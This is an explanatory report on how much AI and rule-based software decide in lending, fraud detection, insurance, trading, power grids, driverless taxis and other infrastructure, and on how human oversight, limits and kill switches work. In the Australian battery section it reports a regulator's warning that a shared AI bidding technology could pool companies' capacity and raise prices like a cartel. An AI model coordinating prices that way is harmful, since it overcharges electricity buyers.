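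As of April 2025, the committee still described AI in credit risk management as in its infancy overall. Some lenders were using it for pre-screening, scoring applications, setting prices and provisioning (putting money aside for expected losses). Software may have made many of the other decisions too, because lenders have long used scorecards, which add up points for things like missed payments and years at the same address. A scorecard whose points statisticians have fitted to past loans has learned from data, and it can refuse an applicant as automatically as any newer model. Some firms in the 2024 survey counted linear models of this general kind as AI, but others may not have. A lender that didn't count them could have automated its decisions decades ago and still appear to have only just started using AI.

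The clearest figure for loans made without a person comes from Upstart, an American vendor whose models assess borrowers for banks and credit unions. It reported that about 90% of the loans made through its platform in 2024 were fully automated, meaning that Upstart's own staff had no part in the process between the customer's first request for a rate and the final step.

Upstart's figure is a share of completed loans, so it leaves out everyone who was refused. If 1,000 people apply, 200 receive loans and 180 of those loans involve no staff, the figure is 90%, regardless of whether staff or software refused the other 800. Refusals were the issue in the SCHUFA case, and applicants have the most reason to want a human involved when they are refused. The figure shows that nearly complete automation of approvals is commercially possible, but it is one company's count of its own business, mostly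 in personal loans, and can't be generalized to consumer lending as a whole.

### Suspected fraud

A fraud model scores each payment within a fraction of a second, often alongside fixed rules. The bank's fraud managers set the threshold for holding or blocking a payment, and must weigh missed fraud against the annoyance and harm of stopping genuine payments.

Fraud is rare, so even a good model produces mostly false alarms. Suppose one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, and the model flags 80% of the fraudulent payments and 0.5% of the genuine ones. Out of a million payments, it will flag 800 fraudulent ones and about 5,000 genuine ones, so only about one flag in seven is correct.

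If an analyst checks 400 flags in a shift, checking all 5,800 would take 14 or 15 shifts. A bank with five analysts on duty can check only 2,000. It can raise the threshold until about that many flags remain and accept more fraud, or it can let the model block payments alone and have staff deal with customers who complain. The size of the fraud team therefore affects how much control the model has. A bank can also ask customers to confirm a payment in its app, which involves a person, but not one who reviews the decision on the bank's behalf.

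Letting a payment through is also a decision, so anyone reporting the share of payments settled without a person needs to say which payments they are counting. If analysts check every flagged payment, 99.4% of all payments are settled without a person, but none of the blocked ones are.

The 2024 survey gives neither number for British banks. It reports only that 33% of firms used AI for fraud detection and that another 31% expected to within three years.

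Fraudsters also change their methods, so somebody has to keep checking that a threshold still works. In the 2026 survey, 94% of firms that completed the full version had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews of their systems.

### Insurance

Insurers first decide whom to cover and at what price (underwriting and pricing), and later which claims to pay. In 2025, the Financial Policy Committee said that insurers widely used AI-based models to support underwriting and pricing. In the 2024 survey, 95% of insurers used AI for something, the highest share of any sector, but only 19 insurers responded.

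A pricing model typically estimates how likely a customer is to claim and how much a claim would cost. If a driver has a 6% chance of making a claim and the average claim is £3,500, the expected cost is £210 a year. Motor insurers may also base the estimate on telematics, which is data from a device or phone that records how the customer drives. The insurer then adds its expenses and a margin. Actuaries and managers set the margin and the limits beyond which the software must refuse a customer or refer the case to an underwriter. A person is likely to review unusual properties and large commercial risks, but probably not an ordinary car policy on a price comparison website, because the customer expects a quote within seconds.

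"Support" is therefore a loose description of what pricing models do, because the model sets the price, within its limits, when no underwriter looks at the quote. A high price can also work as a refusal. If an insurer quotes a young driver £6,000 and he can't afford it, a count of refusals would miss him because the insurer didn't formally turn him away.

An insurance claim starts with the customer's account of what happened. Software checks whether the policy covers it, often by applying fixed rules. A model may then estimate the cost of repairs or the chance of fraud. Managers set a limit below which the system can pay straight away. Claims above the limit, and those that look suspicious or involve an injury, go to a claims handler.

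The most specific figure is again self-reported. Lemonade, an American insurer that sells through an app, said in its 2020 stock market prospectus that its claims software paid or declined about a third of claims without human intervention. In 2021, after criticism of how it analysed customers' videos, Lemonade said that it did not let AI reject claims. Both statements can be true if fixed rules produced the automatic refusals, for instance when a loss was smaller than the customer's deductible. In that case the one-third figure mixes AI with rule-based automation, the same problem as with Cigna's software.

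A third of claims probably also accounts for much less than a third of the money, because the claims easiest to automate tend to be small. If an insurer's software settles 100 claims averaging £200 and its staff settle 200 averaging £3,000, the software handles a third of the claims but only about 3% of the money paid out.

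## How much trading is decided by machines?

Few British firms in the 2026 survey expected to let AI agents execute trades within the following year, but other software has been trading for decades. How much of the market it controls depends on what one counts, because "automated trading" covers three jobs.

Suppose a pension fund manager decides to buy a million shares in a company. An execution algorithm splits the purchase into 2,000 orders of 500 shares and spreads them over the day so that the buying doesn't push up the price. Many of the sellers are market makers, firms that continuously quote prices at which they will buy and sell. Their software updates those quotes many times a second.

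A person made the only investment decision here, but algorithms set the size and timing of every order and produced many of the prices. The machines' share of that day's trading could accurately be reported as 0%, counting investment decisions, or 100%, counting orders.

### Shares

People often say that machines do about 70% of American share trading. One source is Robert Iati's 2009 article *The Real Story of Trading Software Espionage*, which attributed 73% of volume to high-frequency trading firms, which use very fast connections and send and cancel large numbers of orders. Iati, of the research firm TABB Group, included banks' own trading desks and some hedge funds among these firms. The 73% is therefore these firms' share of American trading, not the share of trading decisions that machines made. TABB later put the figure for 2009 at 61%.

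Estimates of machine trading depend on the method at least as much as on the year. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, used two methods in *High-frequency trading activity in the EU* (2014). The first counted firms whose main business was high-frequency trading and attributed 24% of the value traded to them. The second counted any firm that changed or cancelled orders very quickly and gave 43%, about half of it from investment banks. Measured by number of orders, the two methods gave 58% and 76%.

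The newest market-wide figures for the EU appear to be in a later report by ESMA (2021), which uses data from 52 trading venues in 24 countries. High-frequency trading made up around 60% of share volume in 2018 and 2019. This includes both quoting by market makers and other fast strategies, such as exploiting small price differences between exchanges, so it doesn't measure any one of the three jobs.

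ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) gives no percentage, but describes professional trading without algorithms as now an exception. Under its broad definition, trading is algorithmic if a computer sets any aspect of an order beyond where to send it, such as the timing, price or quantity, even if a trader has to authorise each order. Trading where software only alerts a trader to an opportunity doesn't count, unless the execution is algorithmic. In shares, then, machines do nearly all the quoting and probably most of the splitting and timing of professional orders, but none of these figures measures how often machines choose what to buy.

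### Currencies and government bonds

Execution algorithms have a smaller role in currencies. The Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, estimated in *FX execution algorithms and market functioning* (2020) that these algorithms handled 10% to 20% of spot trading (the immediate exchange of one currency for another), or $200–400 billion a day. Its survey of the currency market, conducted every three years, also reports how much trading is electronic, but that figure includes trades made by people clicking on a quoted price. Large dealers and trading firms use software to quote currency prices continuously, and neither figure shows how much trading takes place at those prices.

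The best-known official figure for US government bonds comes from an investigation of 15 October 2014, when prices swung sharply within minutes for no obvious reason. The *Joint Staff Report* (2015), by the US Treasury, the Federal Reserve and other agencies, found that principal trading firms did more than half of the trading on the electronic platforms that dealers use to trade with one another. These firms trade with their own money and mostly use automated strategies. The figure excludes trading between dealers and investors such as pension funds, where a person often asks several dealers for a price and picks one.

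The European bond figures in ESMA's 2021 report, which do not separate government bonds from others, are hard to believe. Almost none of the trading was algorithmic until about the middle of 2019, but around 80% was in the third quarter of that year. Traders are unlikely to have changed their habits so completely in a few months. A change in how venues classified trades seems more likely, though ESMA gives no explanation.

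### Learned models, fixed rules and AI-run funds

None of these percentages separates AI from rule-based automation. ESMA's 2026 definition covers both a program that buys 500 shares every ten minutes and one that uses a neural network.

The clearest evidence on learned models comes from *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms* (2023), a report by the Dutch markets regulator, the AFM. It found that 80% to 100% of the algorithms at the proprietary trading firms it studied used machine learning. The report covered only a few firms, but several of the world's largest market makers are Dutch. An algorithm counts as using machine learning even if its only learned part is a price prediction fed into a program that otherwise follows fixed rules. Learned models are therefore probably common in quoting, though their influence on each quote may vary widely.

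Fixed rules also now determine much of what investors buy. An index fund buys whatever its index contains, in the proportions the index sets. According to the research firm Morningstar, American index funds held about $13.3 trillion by the end of 2023, slightly more than funds whose managers pick investments.

Funds known to let learned models choose are tiny by comparison:

| Fund or firm | What the models do | Amount managed |
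|---|---|---|
| High-Flyer (China) | Deep-learning models drive its trading | About $8 billion (early 2025, press estimates) |
| Bridgewater's machine-learning fund (US) | Makes most investment decisions | About $2 billion (at its launch in 2024) |
| Numerai (US) | Combines predictions from outside data scientists' models | About $450 million (2025) |
| Amplify AI Powered Equity ETF (US) | Ranks and selects shares | A little over $100 million (2024) |

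Together these come to less than a thousandth of the money in American index funds. The real total is certainly larger, because many quantitative hedge funds use learned models and say little about them. The word "AI" in a fund's name also doesn't show who makes the decisions. Bloomberg reported that people at Bridgewater would still oversee risk, data and trade execution. This is nearly the reverse of the pension fund example, in which a person chose the shares and software bought them.

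### The record of who decided

Regulators in the EU and UK already hold a much better record of machine-decided trading than any survey provides. To help them trace market abuse, investment firms must send them a report of each trade in most listed shares, bonds and related derivatives. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590* (2017) requires field 57 to identify the person or algorithm in the firm responsible for the investment decision, and field 59 to identify the one responsible for execution.

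Here is part of an invented report, in which Firm A buys 500 shares on an exchange:

| Field | Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 7: Buyer | Firm A's code | Firm A bought the shares |
| 16: Seller | A clearing house's code | The clearing house stands between buyer and seller |
| 29: Trading capacity | DEAL | Firm A used its own money |
| 57: Investment decision | A trader's national ID | A person chose the shares |
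| 59: Execution | EXEC07 | An algorithm decided how to buy them |

If a model had chosen the shares, its code would appear in field 57 in place of the trader's ID. The ESMA guidelines published by Better Regulation (2016) normally require firms to complete this field whenever they trade with their own money. Firms must complete field 59 in every report. If a client specified the details of the trade, the firm enters "NORE" there, so a count of algorithm codes would miss a client's own algorithm.

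A count of reports can also include the same purchase more than once. In a worked example from ESMA, one investment firm trades through another, and the linked reports have three different entries in field 59: a person or algorithm at the first firm, the second firm's execution algorithm, and NORE.

An algorithm's ID code doesn't show whether it learned from data or follows fixed rules, or whether anyone was watching or could have stopped the order in time. When a person and an algorithm both contribute to a decision, the firm uses its own criteria to decide which was primarily responsible. If a model proposes 300 trades a day and a trader approves them all, one firm may enter the trader in field 57 and another the model. The first firm's entry would record the trader's formal authority, even though the model had real authority over the trades.

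The reports also cover only completed trades, and market makers cancel most of their quotes, so exchanges' own order records are a better source. New British rules in the FCA's *Markets in Financial Instruments* (2026) require venues to keep records of all orders for at least five years. The records must identify any algorithm responsible for the investment decision or the execution, and flag orders that belong to a market-making strategy. Together, these entries could distinguish between choosing trades, executing them and quoting prices.

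Regulators could publish a breakdown of trades by whether a person or an algorithm made the decision, without collecting new data. ESMA's *Call for evidence on the market structure of European equity markets* (2026) used transaction reports to show that the share of trading on the continuous order books of traditional exchanges fell from 35% in 2022 to 27% in 2025. It divided trades by venue and trading method, but not by who or what decided to make them.

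Recent reforms keep the basic distinction but require less detail. The FCA's *Improving the UK transaction reporting regime* (2026) cuts the number of fields from 65 to 52 from 3 April 2028. Exchanges that report trades for members outside the regime will no longer have to identify the individuals involved, a requirement that Katten's *Improving UK Transaction Reporting* describes as a barrier to taking part in the market and a frequent source of errors. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes policy statement in relation to transaction reporting* (2026) says exchanges can instead enter a new code, NPEX, to show that an unnamed person made the decision. The change therefore removes very little of the information needed to measure delegation.

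The loss of currency data is bigger. Spot trades were never part of the regime, and the FCA is now removing currency derivatives. It will rely on a separate set of derivatives reports, which don't identify the person or algorithm that made the decision. Since 3 August 2026, firms that submit those reports have been able to leave currency derivatives out of their transaction reports without facing action from the FCA.

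In the EU, ESMA's *Final Report on RTS 22 on transaction data reporting and RTS 24* (2025) proposed no changes to the fields, because ESMA wanted to review all its reporting rules together. ESMA (2026) completed that review in July and recommended that firms report each transaction only once, a change that needs new legislation. Linklaters' *ESMA’s final report proposes annual net cost savings* adds that ESMA would discourage national regulators from acting over mistakes in certain fields. Firms would then have less reason to complete those fields carefully.

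### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Even a complete record of who made each decision would not show whether a person could have intervened. On 1 August 2012, staff at the American broker Knight Capital had the authority to stop their own trading system, but the company still lost more than $460 million. The system was rule-based automation, and the failure did not involve machine learning.

According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and send them to exchanges. Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the code that signaled to Power Peg when an order was complete, and didn't retest Power Peg afterward.

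In late July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the signal that had once activated Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails citing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

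Seven servers then worked correctly. The eighth kept sending child orders for parent orders that it had already filled. Senior staff soon saw a large position building up in one account, but could not quickly tell where it came from. Their monitoring screen gave no automatic alerts, didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. The system went on trading while engineers looked for the fault. The engineers removed the new code from the seven working servers, which activated Power Peg on those too.

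In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to over 4 million trades, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold short (sold without owning) another $3.15 billion. It lost about $10 million per minute of trading. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013), the loss pushed Knight to the edge of bankruptcy.

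Knight's staff had formal authority over SMARS throughout, but they could do little with it because they had no quick way to understand what was happening and no instructions on when to disconnect. A two-minute meeting about whether to switch off the system would have cost about $20 million.

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the positions were building up, but had not connected it to the software that sent orders. Knight added an average of nearly $2.5 million of positions every second that morning, so a connected limit might have stopped the trading automatically, almost at once.

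### Limits and kill switches

The US already had a rule meant to prevent this kind of failure. Since July 2011, Rule 15c3-5 had required brokers with direct access to exchanges to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders above preset financial limits. The chief executive must certify the controls every year. Knight concluded in its own assessment that it complied, but it did not consider there what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned.

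EU rules require firms to have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders, but it can't undo trades. Knight's orders became trades almost as fast as the system sent them, so cancelling the rest would have helped only if someone had also stopped new ones. A kill function also depends on a person noticing the problem and being willing to halt a business that may be working properly.

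The EU therefore also requires limits that apply before an order reaches the market. ESMA's 2026 briefing lists price limits, maximum order values and volumes, message caps, and throttles on repeated execution. Firms should apply the value and volume limits to parent orders as well as the child orders they are split into, because thousands of small orders can each be within the limits even when their total is not. When a strategy reaches its limit on repeated execution, the system must shut down until a designated employee restarts it, whereas Knight's system kept trading until somebody stopped it.

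Traders can override some warnings, which ESMA calls soft blocks, but should not be able to override a hard block. In May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but accidentally created an order worth $444 billion. The FCA found in 2024 that Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of it, but that the trader could dismiss the warnings about the rest without reading them all. An algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order, and share prices fell sharply in several European markets. The accident shows that a person's approval is a poor substitute for a fixed limit. ESMA and national regulators later reviewed firms' controls and found that most firms had controls, but that they were not always robust.

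Good limits can keep a runaway program from bankrupting its owner, but they do much less to stop a model from making slightly bad trades within every limit, or many firms' models from selling the same shares at once. A model that learns can also change after its owner has tested it. ESMA suggests that firms consider retesting after they retrain a model, and warns that a series of small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested.

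## Which parts of energy, transport and other infrastructure does AI run?

Google has published accounts of its data-centre cooling software from both before and after the software moved from giving advice to controlling equipment. Google's AI subsidiary, DeepMind, built the software in 2016 to recommend settings for fans, ventilation and other cooling equipment. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018), managers decided whether to follow the recommendations. In 2018 Google let the software control the equipment directly at several sites.

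Data centre operators had asked for something like this. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, report that operators had learned new practices from the recommendations, such as spreading the cooling over more equipment, but found that the recommendations took too much effort and supervision to carry out.

### Cooling a data centre

The 2018 system repeats the same loop every five minutes, or 288 times a day:

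1. It collects readings from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect temperature and energy use.
3. The software discards combinations it has low confidence in, and any that break safety limits the operators have defined. It picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use from those that remain.
4. A separate control system in the data centre checks the chosen settings against its own limits, then applies them.

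In the terms used for the bank's fraud model, this system acts alone within limits. Operators can leave AI mode whenever they like, and other software then runs the cooling by the fixed rules that such plants normally use. This makes the fallback more credible than a bank's plan to review millions of payments by hand, as long as somebody updates the fixed rules when the equipment changes.

Gamble and Gao report that the system improved on the plants' historical efficiency by 12% when it launched and by around 30% nine months later. In 2016, DeepMind had announced a larger figure for the earlier advisory system, a 40% cut in the cooling bill. Some of the difference may be because Google deliberately restricted the new system to a narrower range of settings for safety, but the two figures may not measure quite the same thing.

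Both figures come from Google. The 30% saving is measured against past performance, not against similar plants running without AI over the same months, and it applies only to cooling. If cooling takes 10% of a site's electricity, cutting cooling use by 30% reduces the site's total use by 3%.

Later trials elsewhere found smaller savings. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo and colleagues, 2022), by researchers at DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane, reports savings of about 9% and 13% in live experiments at two commercial sites. In 2024 Meta said that a learned controller had cut its supply fans' energy use by 20% in a pilot. These results show that the method works outside the first few buildings, but not what share of the world's data centres use it.

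### What already ran itself on the grid

Electricity grids relied on machines to make fast decisions long before machine learning. Supply and demand have to match from second to second, and when they don't, the grid's frequency drifts from its normal 50 or 60 hertz. Generators correct for this by adjusting their output according to a fixed formula called droop. A generator with a 4% droop setting would move through its whole output range if the frequency changed by 4%. If the frequency falls from 50 to 49.9 hertz, a 0.2% drop, a 500-megawatt generator with that setting raises its output by 0.2/4 of its capacity, or 25 megawatts, without anyone approving the change. Protective relays also disconnect a damaged line within a fraction of a second, before an engineer could read the alarm.

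All of this is rule-based automation, so surveying grid operators only about AI could miss the grid's fastest and most important controls.

Electricity grids have adopted machine learning mainly for forecasting. In 2019 Britain's grid operator said that a machine-learning model developed with the Alan Turing Institute had improved its solar forecasts by a third. This use is advisory, because engineers consult the forecasts when deciding how much spare generation to keep ready and can keep more if they distrust them.

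A forecast can also affect the grid without an engineer acting on it. Australian wind and solar farms may submit forecasts of their own output for the next five minutes, and the market operator's software uses these to set the maximum each farm can be told to produce. The Australian Energy Regulator (AER, 2026) expects more of these forecasts to use machine learning. A machine-learning model could then help determine a farm's output every five minutes, even though everyone involved calls it a forecasting tool.

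### Battery bidding in Australia

Australia's main electricity market has some of the best public figures on automated decisions in infrastructure. Generators and batteries there offer electricity at up to ten prices for every five-minute interval. The market operator's software accepts the cheapest offers first until there is enough supply. Companies can change their offers, or "rebid", until shortly before each interval starts.

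AER's *Wholesale electricity market performance report 2026* (2026) counts 5.4 million rebids in 2020 and 73 million in 2025, or about 200,000 a day in 2025. It attributes the increase to automated bidding. AER's *Automated bidding and utilisation of third-party services Compliance Bulletin* (2026) says automated bidding now accounts for the "vast majority" of rebids by renewable generators and batteries.

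Software called an auto-bidder makes these rebids. WattClarity's *Bidding algorithms* describes how the software estimates when electricity will be most valuable, forms a strategy, turns it into bids and revises them as conditions change. Suppose a battery holds 100 megawatt-hours at 5 p.m., when the price is $150 per megawatt-hour, and the forecast for an hour later is $400. Selling now would bring in $15,000 and waiting would bring in $40,000, so the auto-bidder offers the energy only at high prices. If the wind picks up at 5:20 and the forecast drops to $120, the auto-bidder rebids at a low price to sell straight away.

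If a learned model produces the forecast, it makes sense to count this auto-bidder as AI, for the same reason as the fraud model with a fixed threshold. However, the AER defines auto-bidding as an algorithm that follows "a pre-defined set of instructions or rules", and defines AI separately, in terms close to the OECD's. It notes that an AI system's output may influence an auto-bidder, and that some companies already use complex AI in this way. It describes most existing automation as rule-based, particularly the kind that keeps bids within what the equipment can physically do, and expects machine learning to grow mainly in bidding for profit. The 73 million figure therefore counts rebids in a market where most rebids are now automated, but nobody has published how many of them depended on anything learned from data.

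A count of rebids also exaggerates the number of decisions that matter. Only the last rebid before the deadline affects an interval, so if an auto-bidder rebids four times in five minutes, the first three don't affect what the battery does. *Rebidding in the NEM* (2025), by the analytics firm Modo Energy, found that batteries that rebid more often didn't earn more revenue. Modo also gives a much lower count of 30,000 energy bids a day in 2025, up from 5,000 in 2021. This count appears to leave out frequency control bids, which the regulator found had grown particularly fast, and that probably explains much of the gap.

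These programs also have more batteries to control. AER reports that installed battery capacity rose from 2.2 to 6.1 gigawatts during 2025. Batteries still supply a small share of Australia's electricity, but they can set its price, because the most expensive offer that the market needs sets the price for everyone in a region. AER's *Monitoring performance and analysing trends* found that in a recent quarter, batteries set the price more often than any other source in every region except Tasmania.

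Suppose a region is using 8,000 megawatts and a 100-megawatt battery sets the price. If the battery's auto-bidder raises its bid by $10 per megawatt-hour and the battery still sets the price, buyers pay about $6,700 more for those five minutes, before accounting for any hedging contracts. The battery's owner receives only about $80 of this. Ranking AI systems by megawatts would put this battery far below a coal plant, even if the battery's software affected the price more often.

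### Who is in charge of an auto-bidder?

Traders can usually set limits on an auto-bidder or override it, and how much they do so varies with the company and the day, even for the same product. In an analysis published by WattClarity, an employee of Fluence, which supplies bidding software, examined some days with very high prices in June 2025. On 12 June, some batteries rebid unusually rarely and kept to price ranges that suggested traders were tightly controlling them. Some of Fluence's own customers let the algorithms run on such days, while others added limits and overrides. A company may therefore take back control when the most money is at stake.

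In March 2026 the AER proposed a simple way to identify automated rebids. Companies already had to attach a category code to each rebid, such as "P" for a change at the plant. Under the proposal, they would also add "AB" if an auto-bidder had made the rebid. Fluence opposed this in its *Submission to the Rebidding and Technical Parameters Guideline Review Consultation Paper* (2026), arguing that many automated rebids start with a trader changing a setting, so nearly every bid would carry the tag.

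Fluence sells auto-bidders and has an interest in lighter rules, but the objection is good. If the same tag covers a trader's new price limit and a change the software made without the trader, it does not show which of them decided. That is a reason for a more detailed tag, not for having no tag. European trading reports already have separate fields for whoever chose a trade and whoever executed it.

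The proposal is on hold because the AER postponed the whole review after the market operator proposed to pause a related reform. In a bulletin that followed in August, the AER suggests that a company's records for an automated rebid include the instructions the program relied on, the triggers and their thresholds. System logs are enough if they capture the inputs, decision logic and outputs of each bidding decision. These suggestions aren't binding, but such a log would answer Fluence's objection by showing whether a trader's new setting or a new forecast caused the rebid.

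The bulletin also treats automated bids as higher risk if the company cannot verify or adjust them before they go to the market operator. The March paper had gone further, floating a duty to test and certify each bidding model and to be able to suspend it at any time. It also warned that if several companies use the same outside AI technology, that technology could treat their combined capacity as a single block and raise prices much as a cartel would. The regulator's annual report found no sign of sustained market power across the market as a whole, but said automation is making companies' conduct more complex to assess.

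Not all battery owners use software like this. Energy-Storage.news' *Set it and forget it* covers an analysis of American markets by Gridmatic, an energy company, which found that many batteries offered the same quantity at the same price every hour for long periods. Gridmatic has a commercial interest in saying that this loses money, but a battery can evidently go for weeks without a person or an AI system making a new decision about its price.

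### Driverless taxis

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, runs driverless taxis. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) counts 13 American metropolitan areas with the service as of 1 September. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the service expanded in five markets within a week in late October.

Waymo does not disclose exact fleet sizes, so the most reliable numbers come from California, where companies must report to the state. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, or about 51,000 a day. The cars now drive nearly half their miles there without a passenger. Miles are a better measure of what AI controls than rides, because the software also drives the empty miles, which pose the same risk to a cyclist. China also has large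 driverless services. One operator, Baidu, reported 3.1 million fully driverless rides in the third quarter of 2025.

Carmakers describe automation with a scale from 0 to 5 published by SAE International, an engineering association. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but a driver has to supervise constantly. At Level 4, which covers Waymo's taxis, the car drives itself within set conditions and doesn't need a person to take over. The manufacturer assigns the level based on what it designed the system to do, and no American regulator certifies it.

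Remote staff have limited control over these cars. When a Waymo car meets something confusing, such as a blocked street, it can send a question to a person who sees its cameras and can answer or suggest a path. Waymo says that the car's software keeps driving throughout and may reject the suggestion. If the car still can't continue, someone has to go and move it.

During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, many traffic lights went dark and Waymo cars stopped in the streets, some blocking junctions. Waymo said that its cars normally treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and that they got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes asked staff for confirmation, and Waymo said a surge of these requests caused delays.

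If 600 cars each send a question that takes a minute to answer, and 20 people are on duty, the last car waits half an hour. On a normal day the same 20 people might respond to every question within seconds. Averages for remote help are therefore a poor guide to whether the fallback would work when hundreds of cars need it for the same reason. Waymo said it would give its cars more information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively, which would in effect move some of these decisions from people to the software.

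### What US crash reports record

Since 2021 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving. A crash counts if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it, so a company can't leave one out because the software handed over control or the driver took the wheel just before impact. NHTSA also separates crashes involving Level 2 systems, which a driver must supervise, from those of cars that drive themselves, a distinction that most records of AI make less clearly.

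Under the version of the order that took effect in June 2025, companies have five days to report the most serious crashes, such as those in which somebody dies or goes to hospital. For self-driving cars, they must also report less serious crashes monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000.

The reports do not include the number of miles driven. If one company reports 100 crashes over 50 million miles and another reports 20 over 2 million, the second crashes five times as often per mile but looks safer in the public file. The order also covers every qualifying crash regardless of fault, including when another driver runs into a stationary taxi. Companies can ask NHTSA to withhold details they consider confidential, and Tesla has routinely kept its descriptions of crashes out of the public data.

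NHTSA also depends on companies to be candid. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software then tried to pull over, a fallback meant to make the situation safer, and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA did not mention the dragging, so they left out the part of the crash that showed the fallback was itself an automated decision. In 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty.

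### Rail, ports, telecoms and water

Railways also have an international scale, with grades of automation from 0 to 4. At grade 4, trains run without any staff on board. Railway safety authorities have to approve how a line operates, so its grade is more trustworthy than a marketing label. The International Association of Public Transport counted about 1,000 kilometres of metro line at grade 4 in 2018. The mining company Rio Tinto began running driverless iron ore trains in Western Australia the same year.

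Train automation needs very little AI, because trains run on a fixed track and signalling software calculates safe distances from known speeds and braking curves. An automated metro line can control driving more completely than a Level 2 car does without using any machine learning.

Much the same is true of container ports, where automated cranes and vehicles mostly work in areas closed to people. Rotterdam opened a terminal with driverless vehicles in 1993. In 2021 the International Transport Forum counted about 53 automated terminals worldwide, with around 4% of global capacity. A "semi-automated" terminal generally has automated cranes in its storage yard but uses human drivers to move containers between the yard and the ships, while a "fully automated" one automates both. Neither label shows whether a learned model or a fixed program decides where the containers go.

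Telecom companies rate how autonomous their networks are on a scale from 0 to 5 set by TM Forum, an industry association. At the highest levels, a network detects faults, decides what to do and does it by itself. Operators normally assess themselves, task by task, although TM Forum offers to validate the results. An operator may reach Level 4 for switching off idle mobile masts at night but Level 2 for repairing faults, so a single rating for the whole network doesn't show what the software is allowed to do in each task. Operators advertise high levels to investors and customers, which is a reason to trust the ratings less than California's ride counts.

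The evidence on water is even weaker. Pumps and valves have long followed fixed rules, such as turning on a pump when the water in a tank falls below a certain level. Suppliers sell learned models that look for leaks or suggest cheaper times to pump, but there is no public count of how many utilities let these models operate equipment directly.

### What security agencies ask of operators

In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre and agencies from several allied countries published *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*. The guidance is for operators of critical infrastructure and covers AI in the computers that run physical equipment. The agencies ask operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a human is in the loop, and warn that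 problems with such systems can escalate before staff notice. They also say that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

The agencies ask operators to have a fallback much like Google's. They want operators to set thresholds at which a process leaves AI control, and to be able to return it to ordinary automation or manual operation. They also want staff to regularly practise running equipment without AI, because people who rely heavily on it may lose the skill.

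The guidance asks operators to list their AI components and anything that depends on them, and to log inputs and outputs. The logs should distinguish AI systems from ordinary machines and human users. An investigator could then tell whether a person, a fixed program or a learned model opened a valve, which most infrastructure records can't show today.

The definitions in the guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC could cause the same problem as the OECD's broad one, because they classify some conventional industrial control programs as "non-machine-learning-based AI". The guidance concentrates on machine learning, language models and agents, so it would help if operators that follow it recorded whether each component was trained on data.

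The guidance also includes a table of AI uses at different levels of an industrial network. It places predictive models close to the equipment, where they mostly spot faults and advise operators, and places language models mainly in business systems. The table mixes established uses with potential ones, so readers can't tell from it how common any of them are. The guidance is advisory and includes no reporting requirement.

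The table below sets out who or what controls each kind of infrastructure, and how good the evidence is.

| Asset | Mode of control | Human fallback | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's data-centre cooling | AI acts alone within limits | Staff can leave AI mode, and fixed rules take over | Detailed, but from Google and mostly from 2018 |
| Grid frequency and line protection | Rule-based automation acts alone | Engineers deal with the aftermath | Well understood, but not AI |
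| Grid forecasts | AI advises, or feeds dispatch software directly | Engineers can hold more reserve or intervene | Individual examples |
| Australian battery bidding | Rules and AI act alone within limits | Traders can add limits or override | Good counts of rebids, with no split between AI and rules |
| Driverless taxis | AI acts alone within set conditions | Remote staff advise, and others retrieve stuck cars | Good on rides in California and on crashes, poor on remote help |
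| Driverless metros | Rule-based automation acts alone | Control-room staff | Good counts of lines, though old |
| Container terminals | Mostly rule-based automation, acting alone | Remote crane operators and staff on site | One worldwide count from 2021 |
| Telecom networks | Varies by task | Engineers in operations centres | Mostly operators' ratings of themselves |
| Water systems | Rules act alone, and AI probably mostly advises | Manual operation, if staff keep the skill | Very little |

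## Which business operations does AI run?

Companies that set prices, order stock, buy advertisements or manage workers with software rarely have to tell anyone how the software works. Most of what outsiders know comes from lawsuits, surveys and papers that companies chose to publish. The best-documented pricing system is one that American landlords use, because the US government sued its maker.

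### Setting rents

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents. The amended complaint in the US Department of Justice's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025) describes RealPage's AI Revenue Management product in detail. No court has ruled on the allegations, though the complaint often quotes RealPage's staff and training material.

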